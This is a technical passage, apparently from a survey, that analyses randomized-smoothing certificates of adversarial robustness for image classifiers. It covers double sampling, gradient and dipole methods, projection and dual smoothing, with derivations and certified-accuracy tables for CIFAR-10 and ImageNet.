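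The proof works because the noise lengths under P are skewed. f returns A throughout the ball of radius T and, in the worst case, another label everywhere outside it. Label A then keeps its majority as long as half of the shifted noise stays in the ball. In high dimensions, δ is nearly perpendicular to most noise vectors, so the shift adds about r² to their squared length ‖η‖₂². The ball's squared radius is close to σ²d, the mean squared length under P, but more than half of the noise vectors have a squared length below 0.98σ²d. A can therefore keep its majority for an r² proportional to σ²d. The constant 0.02 is conservative, and the same reasoning gives about 0.29 with the k used on ImageNet.

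The certified radius can grow much less with Gaussian noise, because the noise's squared length varies by only about σ²√(2d). For a classifier that is right only inside the ball, the certified radius can grow no faster than d^(1/4). *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* proves that when k stays fixed as d grows, which includes the Gaussian case, no certification method can reach a radius of a fixed multiple of √d for such a classifier.

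### Do real classifiers meet the condition?

To test the concentration condition, *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* took a robustly trained ImageNet network and the 89 of 100 test images that it classified correctly without noise. For each image, the paper drew 1,000 noise vectors at every length in steps of 10. On most images, the network was almost always right up to some length and almost always wrong beyond it. Images on which accuracy dropped after 194, the typical length at the network's training noise of σ = 0.5, appear to come close to meeting the condition.

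This is weaker than the theorem requires. Even 1,000 correct answers out of 1,000 are consistent with an error rate of up to 0.7% at α = 0.001, and the theorem requires an error rate of zero. Networks trained on generalised Gaussian noise also showed a more gradual drop than this network, which was trained on ordinary Gaussian noise.

Sampling again limits the certified radius to a value that doesn't depend on d. In a simulation with σ = 1, P_con = 0.5 and p_A = 0.6, *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* replaced the perfect score inside the ball with α^(1/n), the lower bound after n unanimous votes. The √d growth quickly faded, but the radius stayed larger than the ordinary radius and increased with n.

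Unless the vote under P is also close to unanimous, 50,000 copies from Q cannot certify a radius above about 3.2σ, however many pixels the image has. Even if every copy receives label A, at a failure probability of 0.0005 f could still be wrong on 15 in 100,000 of the noise vectors in Q. In the worst case, those errors all lie beyond a plane perpendicular to δ. With T = σ√d and ImageNet's k, that plane is about 3.2σ from x. A perturbation longer than that moves at least half of the noise cloud past the plane, where f could be wrong.

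The theorem's radius for ImageNet is 7.8σ. Confirming it by sampling from this Q would take more than 10¹⁵ noisy copies, and that number grows exponentially with d. With both votes, geometry no longer limits the radius for a classifier that meets the condition, but the number of samples still does.

In a second simulation, f erred on some of the noise inside the ball, and the share it got wrong shrank with dimension d as exp(−dᵃ), for values of a from 0.1 to 0.5. (The appendix gives this expression as the probability of a correct answer, apparently by mistake.) The certified radius grew roughly as d^(a/1.18). The same argument about planes limits the radius to 1.42σd^(a/2), so it cannot keep growing at the fitted rate.

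### Measured gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy at five ℓ2 radii for networks trained on noisy images. Each entry is the best result among σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 at that radius. Every row uses 100,000 samples per image and α = 0.001. The generalised Gaussian rows come from *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, which tested 1,000 images per dataset. The Gaussian rows come from Shu and colleagues, who also trained their networks on generalised Gaussian noise.

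| Images | Noise and number of votes | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Generalised Gaussian, one | 41.3% | 18.9% | 10.2% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Generalised Gaussian, two | 42.7% | 20.6% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian, two | 42.6% | 21.5% | 12.7% | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet | Generalised Gaussian, one | 47.0% | 33.2% | 21.4% | 13.7% | 3.6% |
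| ImageNet | Generalised Gaussian, two | 48.4% | 35.3% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 5.7% |
| ImageNet | Gaussian, two | 51.6% | 38.0% | 26.9% | 21.5% | 11.4% |

With the same generalised noise, the second vote helps at nearly every radius. The largest gain in the table is five percentage points, on ImageNet at radius 2.0. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the improvement on CIFAR-10, with most of their figures within two points of the originals, but lacked the computing power to test ImageNet. They also found that using more than 10,000 samples barely increased the average radius.

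But Gaussian noise does as well or better almost everywhere, and the second vote adds nothing to it. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* acknowledges that ordinary certificates with Gaussian noise and strong training match or slightly exceed its results. At radius 3.0, close to what an ℓ∞ guarantee of 2/255 requires on ImageNet, Gaussian noise certifies twice as many images. The generalised noise loses more certified accuracy than the second vote recovers.

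The training method may be part of the problem. When the same paper applied generalised noise to the ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise, the second vote roughly doubled the certified radii. Training on generalised noise increased the radii both with and without the second vote, but narrowed the gap between them. The second vote helps most when f is nearly perfect inside a ball, and no existing training method is designed to achieve that.

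Shu and colleagues varied the exponent in the generalised Gaussian, replacing the square of the noise length with other powers. In theory, exponents below 2 give larger certificates to a classifier that satisfies the concentration condition. On real networks, higher exponents did better, which they attribute to imperfect concentration. Raising the exponent from 2 to 8 increased certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 6.4 points, from 2.2% to 8.6% at radius 3.25, where Gaussian noise gave 10.1%. A higher exponent makes the noise lengths vary less, as they do under Gaussian noise, and the benefit of the second vote shrank as the exponent rose. They think Gaussian performance is probably the upper limit.

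### Many distributions, used only for measurement

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to any number of distributions. One of them defines the smoothed classifier. The others only gather information about f, so they can use any noise without reducing the smoothed classifier's accuracy. The certificate is the worst case over every classifier that matches f's vote under all the distributions. Adding a distribution never enlarges this set, so the certificate never gets worse if the probabilities are exact.

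They compare it with a perfect certificate, which uses complete knowledge of f. Their first theorem shows how far a certificate based on a single vote can fall below the perfect one when the noise is uniform in a ball of radius r and f returns A everywhere outside a cone with its tip at x. As the cone narrows to nothing, the vote share guaranteed by the perfect certificate rises to 1, while the single vote guarantees only the fraction of the shifted ball that overlaps the original, which tends to zero as d grows.

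This result keeps r fixed, so the noise per pixel shrinks as 1/√d. If r instead grows as σ√d, a shift of length σ leaves an overlap of about 62% when d is large. The single vote still underestimates f, but the shortfall no longer approaches 1.

For smoothing with uniform noise in a cube, the main theorem of Ettedgui and colleagues shows that, given any classifier with a reasonably regular decision boundary and any margin ξ > 0, some finite set of noise distributions gives a certificate within ξ of the perfect one. They prove this by dividing the space around x into a grid of small cubes and taking a separate vote with uniform noise in each. They keep only the cubes where f always returns A. The combined volume of these cubes underestimates the volume of A's region, and the error goes to zero as the grid gets finer.

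The number of cubes grows exponentially with d. Even two per coordinate would make 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ cubes for an ImageNet image, a number with more than 45,000 digits. The theorem also assumes that each cube's probability is known exactly, so it doesn't account for the samples needed to estimate it. To keep the total failure probability at 0.001 across all the cubes, a union bound would require about 150,500 unanimous samples per cube to show that f answers A on more than half of it, and no finite number of samples would show that f always answers A there.

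Knowing the shape of the decision boundary would greatly reduce the computation needed. If the boundary is a cone with its tip at x, the votes under two uniform distributions of different radii determine the cone's angle, which gives the perfect certificate. Ettedgui and colleagues hope that something similar is possible for neural networks with piecewise linear boundaries, but have not shown it.

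They tested whether certificates based on a single vote could be improved, using CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise. If a single-vote certificate is perfect, A's share of the vote must fall as the noise radius increases. When they raised the radius by 0.05, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. But such a small increase may barely change the vote, so sampling error could explain some of these rises.

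They did not implement a certificate. The main difficulty is finding the multipliers, one for each distribution, that describe the worst-case classifier. For Gaussian probes, they show that the necessary probabilities can be computed by simulating two numbers per draw, the noise along δ and the length of the remaining noise, instead of all d coordinates. The optimisation then takes less computation, but each vote still requires running the network on thousands of full-size noisy images.

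## How many samples does gradient information cost in high dimension?

CERTIFY counts how many noisy copies receive label A but does not use where those copies lie. If they lie mostly to one side of the image, moving the image away from that side lowers A's share of the vote. But if they lie evenly on all sides, no small move changes the share much, and a larger certificate is possible. The same kind of noise can be used to distinguish these cases, but doing so gets harder as the dimension grows, while counting votes does not.

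### A gradient from labels alone

Write p_A(x) for label A's share of the vote at x. Its gradient ∇p_A(x) is a list of d numbers, the rates at which the share changes as each coordinate of x changes. As before, F(η) is 1 if f labels x + η as A and 0 otherwise. Moving the image by a small step s multiplies the density of noisy copies at x + η by about 1 + ηᵀs/σ², so A's share changes by the average of F(η)ηᵀs/σ². Hence

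∇p_A(x) = E[ηF(η)]/σ².

This is Stein's identity, which needs only the labels f returns and the noise vectors that produced them. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, tried using it to attack smoothed classifiers. The attack was weak, they suspected, because the estimated gradient varied too much from sample to sample.

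From here on, let G = σ∇p_A(x), which measures the change in A's share per standard deviation of noise.

### What a short gradient rules out

The half-space behind the ordinary certificate has the steepest gradient that any classifier with the same p_A can have. Its length is

‖G‖₂ = φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)),

where φ is the standard normal density. This is 0.40 at p_A = 0.5, 0.18 at 0.9 and 0.027 at 0.99. If G is shorter than that, f cannot be the half-space, and the worst case must be milder.

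The new worst case is a slab. Label A wins between two parallel boundaries, one at a distance aσ from x on the attacker's side and the other at a distance bσ on the far side. The distances a and b must match the two known facts:

Φ(a) + Φ(b) = 1 + p_A and φ(a) − φ(b) = ‖G‖₂.

The certified radius R is the shift at which A's share falls to one half:

Φ(a − R/σ) + Φ(b + R/σ) = 3/2.

Moving the far boundary to infinity recovers the half-space and the ordinary radius. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, 2020) and Levine, Kumar and colleagues (*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, 2020) derived this certificate at about the same time. Levine and colleagues also proved that no larger certificate is possible given only p_A and the length of the gradient.

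Even an exact gradient increases the certified radius only a little. The increase is largest when the gradient is zero and the slab is symmetric. With p_A = 0.8, one tenth of the noisy copies then lie beyond each boundary, and the radius rises from 0.84σ to 1.27σ. The mislabelled copies on the far side don't help the attacker, but only half of them have to be there, even in 150,528 dimensions, because two opposite regions are enough to make the gradient zero. Solving the equations for every p_A gives a maximum gain of 0.46σ, near p_A = 0.7. For an ImageNet classifier with σ = 1, that would add at most 0.3 of a brightness level to the ℓ∞ radius.

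Levine and colleagues call this a negative result. They saw the same pattern on a two-dimensional test set in which one class partly surrounds the other. With 100 million samples per point, the radii grew noticeably only for the surrounded class, especially near its centre, where A's share peaks and the gradient is small.

### Small errors in 150,528 coordinates

The certificate requires an upper bound on ‖G‖₂. The obvious estimate of G is the average of (F(η) − ½)η/σ over n noisy copies. Subtracting ½ reduces the variance, and it doesn't change the expected value because the noise averages to zero.

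Each coordinate of this estimate has a standard error of about 1/(2√n), or 0.0016 at n = 100,000. By Pythagoras's theorem, the errors in d coordinates combine into an error vector of length

½√(d/n).

This error is 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on ImageNet. The ImageNet error is longer than any gradient a smoothed classifier can have, so even an image with zero gradient would appear to have one steeper than is possible. Subtracting p_A instead of ½ lowers the error to √(p_A(1 − p_A)d/n), but the longest possible gradient also shrinks as p_A rises. At p_A = 0.9 on ImageNet, the error is 0.37 and the gradient is at most 0.18.

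To keep the error fixed, n must grow in proportion to d. Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that estimating the whole vector requires 10 billion samples for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet. At the speed of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet runs, a trillion samples would take about 35 years per image. Those sample counts correspond to an error of only 0.0002 to 0.0003, far smaller than a certificate at moderate p_A requires.

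Averaging the gradients of f itself, which training software can compute, doesn't avoid the problem. A classifier that returns only labels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A network's class scores have useful gradients, but Levine and colleagues point out that these can be zero at nearly all noisy copies and very large in a thin region that the samples miss. In their example, the true average is 1, but all N samples give 0 more than half the time.

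### Multiplying two half-samples

The ℓ2 certificate needs only the length of G, not its direction. Mohapatra and colleagues split the noisy copies into two halves and compute a separate estimate from each, X = G + e₁ and Y = G + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent errors. The inner product of the two estimates is

XᵀY = ‖G‖₂² + Gᵀ(e₁ + e₂) + e₁ᵀe₂.

Both error terms average to zero, so the inner product estimates ‖G‖₂² without bias. The squared length of a single estimate would be biased upward because it includes the squared error, which is positive and adds up over all d coordinates. In e₁ᵀe₂, positive and negative products mostly cancel, leaving a standard error of about √d/(2n).

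On ImageNet with 100,000 samples, that is 0.0019. Its square root, 0.044, is roughly the length of the shortest gradient that the estimate can distinguish from zero. Reducing this length to 0.01 takes about 1.9 million samples, whereas the single estimate would need 376 million for an error of the same length. The required n now grows with √d, so doubling an image's width and height doubles the number of samples instead of quadrupling it.

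A certificate needs a bound that holds with high probability, which requires more samples. If the measured inner product is zero, Mohapatra and colleagues' bound limits ‖G‖₂ to about 43/√n on ImageNet at α = 0.001. Their table presents the estimators as bounds on ∇p_A, but their theorem concerns σ²∇p_A, so the table applies as printed only at σ = 1. The last column below gives the number of samples at which this bound on ‖G‖₂ falls to half the steepest possible gradient. The radii ignore sampling error in p_A.

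| p_A | Ordinary radius | Radius, gradient at half its maximum | Radius, gradient zero | ImageNet samples to prove the gradient is below half its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.39σ | 0.68σ | 49,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 1.01σ | 1.27σ | 93,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.43σ | 1.64σ | 240,000 |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.43σ | 2.58σ | 10 million |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 3.17σ | 3.29σ | 640 million |

With a practical number of samples, gradient information helps only where the vote is fairly close. With 100,000 samples, the bound on the gradient exceeds the steepest possible gradient once p_A passes about 0.93, so it adds nothing to radii above 1.5σ. With the 1.25 million samples that Mohapatra and colleagues used on ImageNet, these thresholds rise to about 0.985 and 2.2σ. By contrast, the number of samples needed to bound p_A does not increase with image size.

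Splitting α between the bounds on p_A and the gradient also slightly loosens the bound on p_A, so a poor gradient estimate can give a smaller certificate than the ordinary one.

### Larger gains for other norms

The gradient's direction also affects the shape of the certified region. An ordinary certificate covers a ball, but Mohapatra and colleagues certify a region that extends least far against the gradient, where A's share falls fastest, and furthest along it. The ℓ2 radius depends on how far the region extends against the gradient. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit does best by changing one coordinate, and that change may be nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

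A linear classifier is the extreme case because its gradient has the maximum length. Only a half-space can produce that length, so p_A and G together identify f completely, and the certified region becomes the whole half-space. Suppose f compares an image's mean brightness with a threshold and the ordinary radius is R. An attacker who changes only one coordinate must move it by R√d to cross the threshold, so the ℓ1 radius grows from R to R√d, a factor of 388 on ImageNet. The ℓ∞ radius stays at R/√d, because brightening every pixel is the best attack on this classifier. If f instead depended on a single coordinate, the ℓ∞ radius would rise from R/√d to R.

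These gains assume an exact gradient. Computing the ℓ1 radius requires ‖G‖₂ and the largest single component of G. The number of samples needed to estimate that component grows only logarithmically with d. Computing the ℓ∞ radius requires the sum of the absolute values of G's components, and the number of samples needed to estimate that sum again grows in proportion to d.

Mohapatra and colleagues tested the method on Cohen and colleagues' networks. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, certified accuracy rose only marginally against ℓ2 attacks but substantially against ℓ1 attacks and ℓ2 attacks confined to the red channel. Uniform noise still gave better ℓ1 results, though it does poorly against ℓ2 attacks. They reported an ℓ∞ gain only for CIFAR-10, a small one obtained with 4 million samples per image. On ImageNet, most of the gains came at small radii. When they projected the ℓ1 results to as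 many as 6.4 million samples, the gains extended to larger radii, but not to the largest.

In principle, higher derivatives could remove the dimension barrier. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that the Taylor series of a Gaussian-smoothed classifier converges everywhere. Knowing every derivative at x would therefore determine A's share at every other point, and so the exact region where A keeps a majority. The impossibility proofs for ℓ∞ do not apply to such a certificate, because it uses more than the class probabilities at x. But at an ImageNet image, the smoothed classifier has 11 billion distinct second derivatives for each class, and Ettedgui and colleagues describe even the first derivatives as "extremely expensive to compute".

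### Classifying opposite noise vectors

Levine and colleagues estimated the gradient less efficiently. They paired the samples and averaged the inner products of the pairs. With 100,000 samples, this gives 50,000 products, whereas multiplying two half-sample averages in effect uses all 2.5 billion pairings across the halves. Their error bound therefore requires n to grow in proportion to d. ImageNet would require about 1.3 billion samples just to reduce the error in ‖G‖₂² to the largest value that ‖G‖₂² can have. They tested the method on handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, and even there it needed 10 million samples for significant gains.

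They therefore proposed a substitute, Gaussian dipole smoothing, in which f classifies both x + η and x − η for every noise vector η. These two copies lie on opposite sides of the image x, so if f mislabels both, no single shift can move towards both. The smoothed classifier doesn't change, because −η has the same distribution as η.

Let c₂ be the probability that both copies receive label A, and c₁ the probability that x + η does but x − η does not, so that p_A = c₁ + c₂. After a shift of length r standard deviations, A keeps at least

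Φ(Φ⁻¹(c₁) − r) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + c₂)/2) − r) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − c₂)/2) − r)

of the vote, and the certificate holds as long as this exceeds ½.

If f never mislabels both copies of a pair, the formula gives the ordinary radius. If it always mislabels either both copies or neither, c₁ is zero and the radius is the same as for a gradient of zero. As an intermediate case, suppose p_A = 0.8 and half of the mislabelled copies have a mislabelled partner. Then c₂ is 0.7, c₁ is 0.1, and the radius rises from the ordinary 0.84σ to 1.01σ.

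Since c₁ and c₂ are probabilities of single events, the number of samples needed to bound them does not depend on d. However, 100,000 runs of the network yield only 50,000 independent pairs, and α has to cover two bounds. For a unanimous vote, these two changes lower the sampling limit only from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. The loss is small because the certificate can place half of the possible unseen errors on the far side of the image.

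Levine and colleagues tested dipole smoothing on 500 ImageNet images with 100,000 samples each and on 100 images with a million each, at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The improvements were modest and clearest with a million samples. Images with small certificates gained most, while those with large certificates typically lost less than 1%. At σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the method appeared to do worse than ordinary smoothing, but Levine and colleagues traced this to rounding. When all samples of an image received the same label, their code recorded the certified radius as 1.89 for dipole smoothing and 1.91 for ordinary smoothing. This rounding turned a loss of about 0.6% into one of just over 1%, which moved many images into a worse category on the chart.

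### Limiting the slope of the base classifier

Restricting f also makes the worst case less steep. Suppose f returns a score between 0 and 1 for label A instead of a yes or no, and the score changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance. Such a function is called L-Lipschitz, and it cannot jump from 1 to 0 at a boundary as the half-space does. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) shows that this restriction lowers the maximum slope of the smoothed score, without requiring a gradient estimate from samples.

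The steepest case is a ramp of width 1/L centred on x. The smoothed score then has a slope of L times the probability that the noise along the ramp stays within 1/(2L) of x. At σ = 0.25, a limit of L = 1 reduces the maximum slope from 1.60 to 0.95, while L = 4 reduces it only to 1.53.

Delattre and colleagues derive larger radii from a limit on the slope near x, but find that the advantage fades when p_A is high or σ is large. The designer must also know L. Levine and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable for ordinary deep networks and that the available upper bounds are usually very large. They object to solving this by building a network with a small L, because smoothing is meant to certify networks of any design. The gain is also smallest at the noise levels that ℓ∞ guarantees on ImageNet require. At σ = 1, even L = 1 lowers the maximum slope by only 4%.

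## Can the smoothing be done in fewer dimensions?

Blum and colleagues suggested getting around their impossibility result by reducing the image's dimension before smoothing it. The tools they named are principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most, and auto-encoders, which are networks that learn to compress an image and rebuild it. The impossibility proofs concern certificates that must hold for every base classifier on all d coordinates. A classifier that receives only m numbers computed from the image is more restricted, so a larger certificate may be possible.

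### From the reduced space back to the image

Let U be a matrix with d rows and m columns, where the columns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Then Uᵀx describes the image x by m numbers and discards the rest. The designer adds Gaussian noise to these numbers, rebuilds an image from them and passes it to the network. Suppose CERTIFY returns a radius R in the reduced space. An attacker who adds δ to the original image moves the m numbers by Uᵀδ, so the label cannot change as long as

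‖Uᵀδ‖₂ < R.

A projection never lengthens a vector, so every δ shorter than R meets this condition and the ℓ2 guarantee carries over to the original image. If δ lies entirely in the discarded directions, Uᵀδ is zero and the label stays the same however large δ is.

If a reduction can lengthen a change δ by a factor of L, the guarantee shrinks to R/L. A learned map such as an auto-encoder therefore needs a proven bound on L, as Khilji and colleagues note, but the available bounds for deep networks are usually very large. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) describes an earlier method that uses orthogonal encoders, which keep the radius the same, mainly to speed up sampling. The reduction must also be the same for every image, because if U depended on x, the attacker could change U as well.

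### Does projection leave room for more noise?

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, argue that the smoothing can be done in fewer dimensions. Noise in an m-dimensional subspace has a typical length of σ√m, compared with σ√d in the full d-dimensional space, so σ could be √(d/m) times as large before the noise overwhelmed the image.

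But they also prove that adding noise inside the subspace is equivalent to adding it to all d coordinates and then projecting, because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction. Projected smoothing is therefore ordinary smoothing with a base classifier that projects its input first, and the sampling limit is still 3.81σ at 100,000 samples. A network trained on ordinary noisy images could learn the projection, and it would then tolerate the same σ. The block averaging described earlier is a projection of this kind, apart from a scale factor. An explicit projection can still help in practice, since the network doesn't have to learn which directions to ignore.

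Their CIFAR-10 experiments suggest that projection helps, though the increase in noise was modest. They kept 200 of the 1,024 principal components in each colour, so by the length argument σ could rise by a factor of 2.26. The best results came at about half that factor, or 13% more noise than the unprojected network received. They compared their classifiers with those that Salman and colleagues had trained adversarially. Among classifiers that certified at least 35% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, projection raised accuracy on unaltered images from about 50% to about 65%. The unprojected classifiers did better at very small radii, because projection loses some detail.

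### Brightening every pixel

An ℓ∞ attacker can move the input to any corner of a cube, so the certified radius depends on how long such a move can be after projection. Let N be the greatest length after projection when every coordinate changes by 1, up or down. The certified ℓ∞ radius is then R/N instead of R/√d.

Awasthi and colleagues state that N lies between √m and √d. It cannot be below √m because, if the attacker picks signs at random, the squared length that survives is m on average. With m = 1,000 on ImageNet, N could be as low as 32 instead of 388, which would raise the largest ℓ∞ radius at σ = 1 with 100,000 samples from 2.5 brightness levels to 31.

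This is hard to achieve with photographs. If the projection preserves overall brightness, it does not shrink the change an attacker makes by brightening every pixel equally, and N is exactly √d. Removing overall brightness is not enough, because brightening the left half and darkening the right half by the same amount gives a change of the same length. The projection would have to discard a large part of every such pattern, but broad light and dark areas are much of what the leading principal components of photographs describe.

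Awasthi and colleagues search for better projections using a version of PCA that favours directions with few non-zero entries. They apply the ℓ∞ limit to the coefficients of a discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, so their guarantee covers different perturbations from those allowed by the usual limit on pixel values. Computing N exactly is NP-hard, so their algorithm returns a proven upper bound, based on a relaxation that overstates N by a factor of at most 1.25.

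### A cylinder instead of a ball

Pfrommer and colleagues focus on the perturbations that projection discards. They project CIFAR-10 images from 3,072 dimensions onto the first 450 principal components, and images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, onto the first 150. The certified region is a ball of radius R in the kept directions, extended without limit in all the others, like a cylinder.

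The extension does not raise the usual score, because the largest ball that fits inside the cylinder still has radius R. The measured radii on CIFAR-10 are close to those of ordinary smoothing. The comparison is therefore by volume, and it includes only the part of the region within the cube of valid pixel values, because the whole cylinder has infinite volume.

Computing that volume exactly is impractical, so they derive a lower bound:

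π^(m/2) / Γ(m/2 + 1) · Rᵐ · (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d − m).

All the factors except the last give the volume of an m-dimensional ball of radius R, where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The last factor is a lower bound on the volume of a slice through the cube in the discarded directions. Jeffrey Vaaler proved in 1979 that any flat slice through the centre of a cube with side 1 has a volume of at least 1, whatever the slice's dimension. Subtracting 2R from the cube's side leaves room to add the ball without going outside the valid range. Subtracting 2t allows for a slice that misses the centre, where t is the smallest ℓ∞ distance from mid-grey to any point that differs from x only in the discarded directions.

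The volume of an ordinary d-dimensional ball has Γ(d/2 + 1) in its denominator, which grows far faster with image size than Γ(m/2 + 1) does if m stays small. On CIFAR-10, the median certified volume for correctly classified images was 10⁻³¹⁷⁵ with projection and 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ without it, while accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.8% with projection. On SVHN, the volumes were 10⁻¹⁵⁷⁸ with projection and 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰ without it. Each figure comes from 500 test images with a million samples per image.

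These volume ratios look smaller when converted to lengths. A gain of 1,202 orders of magnitude in 3,072 dimensions is equivalent to making a ball's radius 2.5 times as large. The gain on SVHN corresponds to a radius 7.6 times as large.

The volume bound also barely reflects the certified radius R. The bound first rises with R and then falls, so Pfrommer and colleagues cap R at m(1 − 2t)/(2d). At t = 0.4, which they consider typical, this cap is 0.015 on CIFAR-10. Two such images with certified radii of 0.02 and 2 would therefore receive the same volume, even though an attacker working in the kept directions would find the first far easier to change.

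The discarded directions matter if attackers can use them. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprojected network using only the principal components that account for the last 1% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The attack needed an ℓ∞ limit roughly four times as large to succeed about as often as an unrestricted one, and people could still easily recognise the altered images. They then attacked smoothed classifiers in nearly the same way. As the ℓ∞ limit rose from 8/255 to 32/255, the accuracy of ordinary smoothing fell from 76% to 59%, while the projected classifier stayed at 79%. When the attacker could also make a change of ℓ2 length 1.0 in the main directions, both classifiers did badly, with accuracies of 34% and 35% at the smaller limit. Projection thus removes the weakness in the discarded directions but not the larger one in the main directions.

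Pfrommer and colleagues did not test ImageNet, because finding t requires an optimisation over d − m variables that did not fit in their computer's memory. However, t is needed only to calculate the volume. Checking whether a certificate covers a particular δ requires only computing ‖Uᵀδ‖₂.

### Splitting an image into two halves

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* divides an image's pixels between two smaller images with m and n′ coordinates, where m + n′ = d. This keeps every pixel, whereas a projection discards part of the image. From each 2-by-2 block, one smaller image takes the two pixels on one diagonal and the other takes the remaining two. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so both smaller images still show the whole scene. The method resizes them to the original dimensions and gives each to its own network. (An unrelated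 2025 method with the same name concerns the choice of noise level.)

Each half gets a separate vote under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the label with the highest average share wins. Write p₁ and p₂ for label A's shares, and r₁ and r₂ for the ℓ2 lengths of the attacker's changes to the two halves. By the ordinary Gaussian argument, A keeps a combined share of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r₁/σ) + Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) − r₂/σ).

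With two labels, A wins if this sum exceeds 1. Since Φ(u) + Φ(v) exceeds 1 exactly when u + v is positive, A is safe as long as

r₁ + r₂ < σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The halves share no pixels, so the whole perturbation has length √(r₁² + r₂²). For a given sum r₁ + r₂, that length is smallest when the attacker splits the change evenly, and it then equals (r₁ + r₂)/√2. The certified radius is therefore

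R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If both votes equal p_A, the radius is √2·σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is 41% larger than the ordinary certificate for the same σ and vote. The ℓ∞ radius also rises by 41%, because an attacker who changes every pixel divides the change evenly anyway.

Ordinary smoothing can match this radius if the two half-images are nearly identical, by the block-averaging argument. If the full image has noise of √2·σ, averaging each pixel with its partner on the other diagonal gives a half-size image with noise of σ. The vote is still p_A, so the ordinary formula gives a radius of √2·σΦ⁻¹(p_A). A fair comparison is therefore between dual smoothing at σ and ordinary smoothing at √2·σ.

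### Is 1/√m + 1/√n′ a slower decline?

The paper presents dual smoothing as a remedy for the 1/√d decline in Wu and colleagues' upper bound on the ℓ2 radius, a decline that appears only if σ shrinks as the image grows. Applying that bound to each half and combining the results as above gives

R < (5/√2)(ρ₁/√m + ρ₂/√n′),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the radii of balls that hold roughly a share p₁ or p₂ of the noisy copies of each half. The paper summarises this as a bound that declines at a rate of 1/√m + 1/√n′.

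With equal halves, m and n′ are both d/2, and the sum is 2√2/√d, or about 2.8/√d. Only the constant differs from before. The factor of 2.8 overstates the difference because it omits two other changes. The combined bound has an extra factor of 1/√2, which reduces 2.8 to 2. Each ball also surrounds an image with half as many coordinates, so for Gaussian noise its radius is about σ√(d/2) instead of σ√d, which reduces 2 to √2. At a fixed σ, the upper bound is therefore about 7.1σ for dual smoothing and 5σ for ordinary smoothing on images of any size, the same 41% difference as between the certificates.

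More parts would raise the constant further. With k parts and equal votes, an attacker who splits the change evenly limits the radius to √k·σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For the radius to grow with √d, the number of parts would have to grow with d, so each network would receive a picture of fixed size. The worst case is also harder to compute for k above 2, because it requires solving a non-convex optimisation problem, and the paper offers no reliable way to do this.

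### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy for networks trained on images with Gaussian noise. Each row covers two noise levels and reports the better result at each radius. The lower pair of noise levels for dual smoothing, 0.18 and 0.36, makes the comparison nearly fair because they are close to 0.25/√2 (0.177) and 0.5/√2 (0.354).

| Images | Smoothing and σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
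|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, 0.25 and 0.5 | 76.2% | 42.4% | 22.2% | 9.9% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dual, 0.18 and 0.36 | 83.4% | 50.2% | 24.7% | 10.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dual, 0.25 and 0.5 | 78.1% | 48.7% | 24.5% | 12.9% | 4.6% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary, 0.25 and 0.5 | 67.0% | 48.4% | 38.0% | 28.4% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Dual, 0.18 and 0.36 | 70.6% | 52.0% | 38.4% | 25.4% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Dual, 0.25 and 0.5 | 67.6% | 49.6% | 35.6% | 29.8% | 21.0% |

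These results use 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500 ImageNet images, with 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. Dual smoothing draws that many samples for each half, so it runs a network 200,000 times per image. (The algorithm appears to allow each half's lower bound the full α, so the total failure probability may reach 0.002. Correcting this would barely change the radii.)

At the matched noise levels, dual smoothing certifies eight percentage points more CIFAR-10 images than ordinary smoothing at radius 0.5, and four points more on ImageNet. The advantage on ImageNet disappears by radius 1.0, and at 1.5 dual smoothing does worse. Since ordinary smoothing could in principle match dual smoothing, the gains at small radii probably come from training. Two networks on half-images may learn to handle the noise better than one network on the full image.

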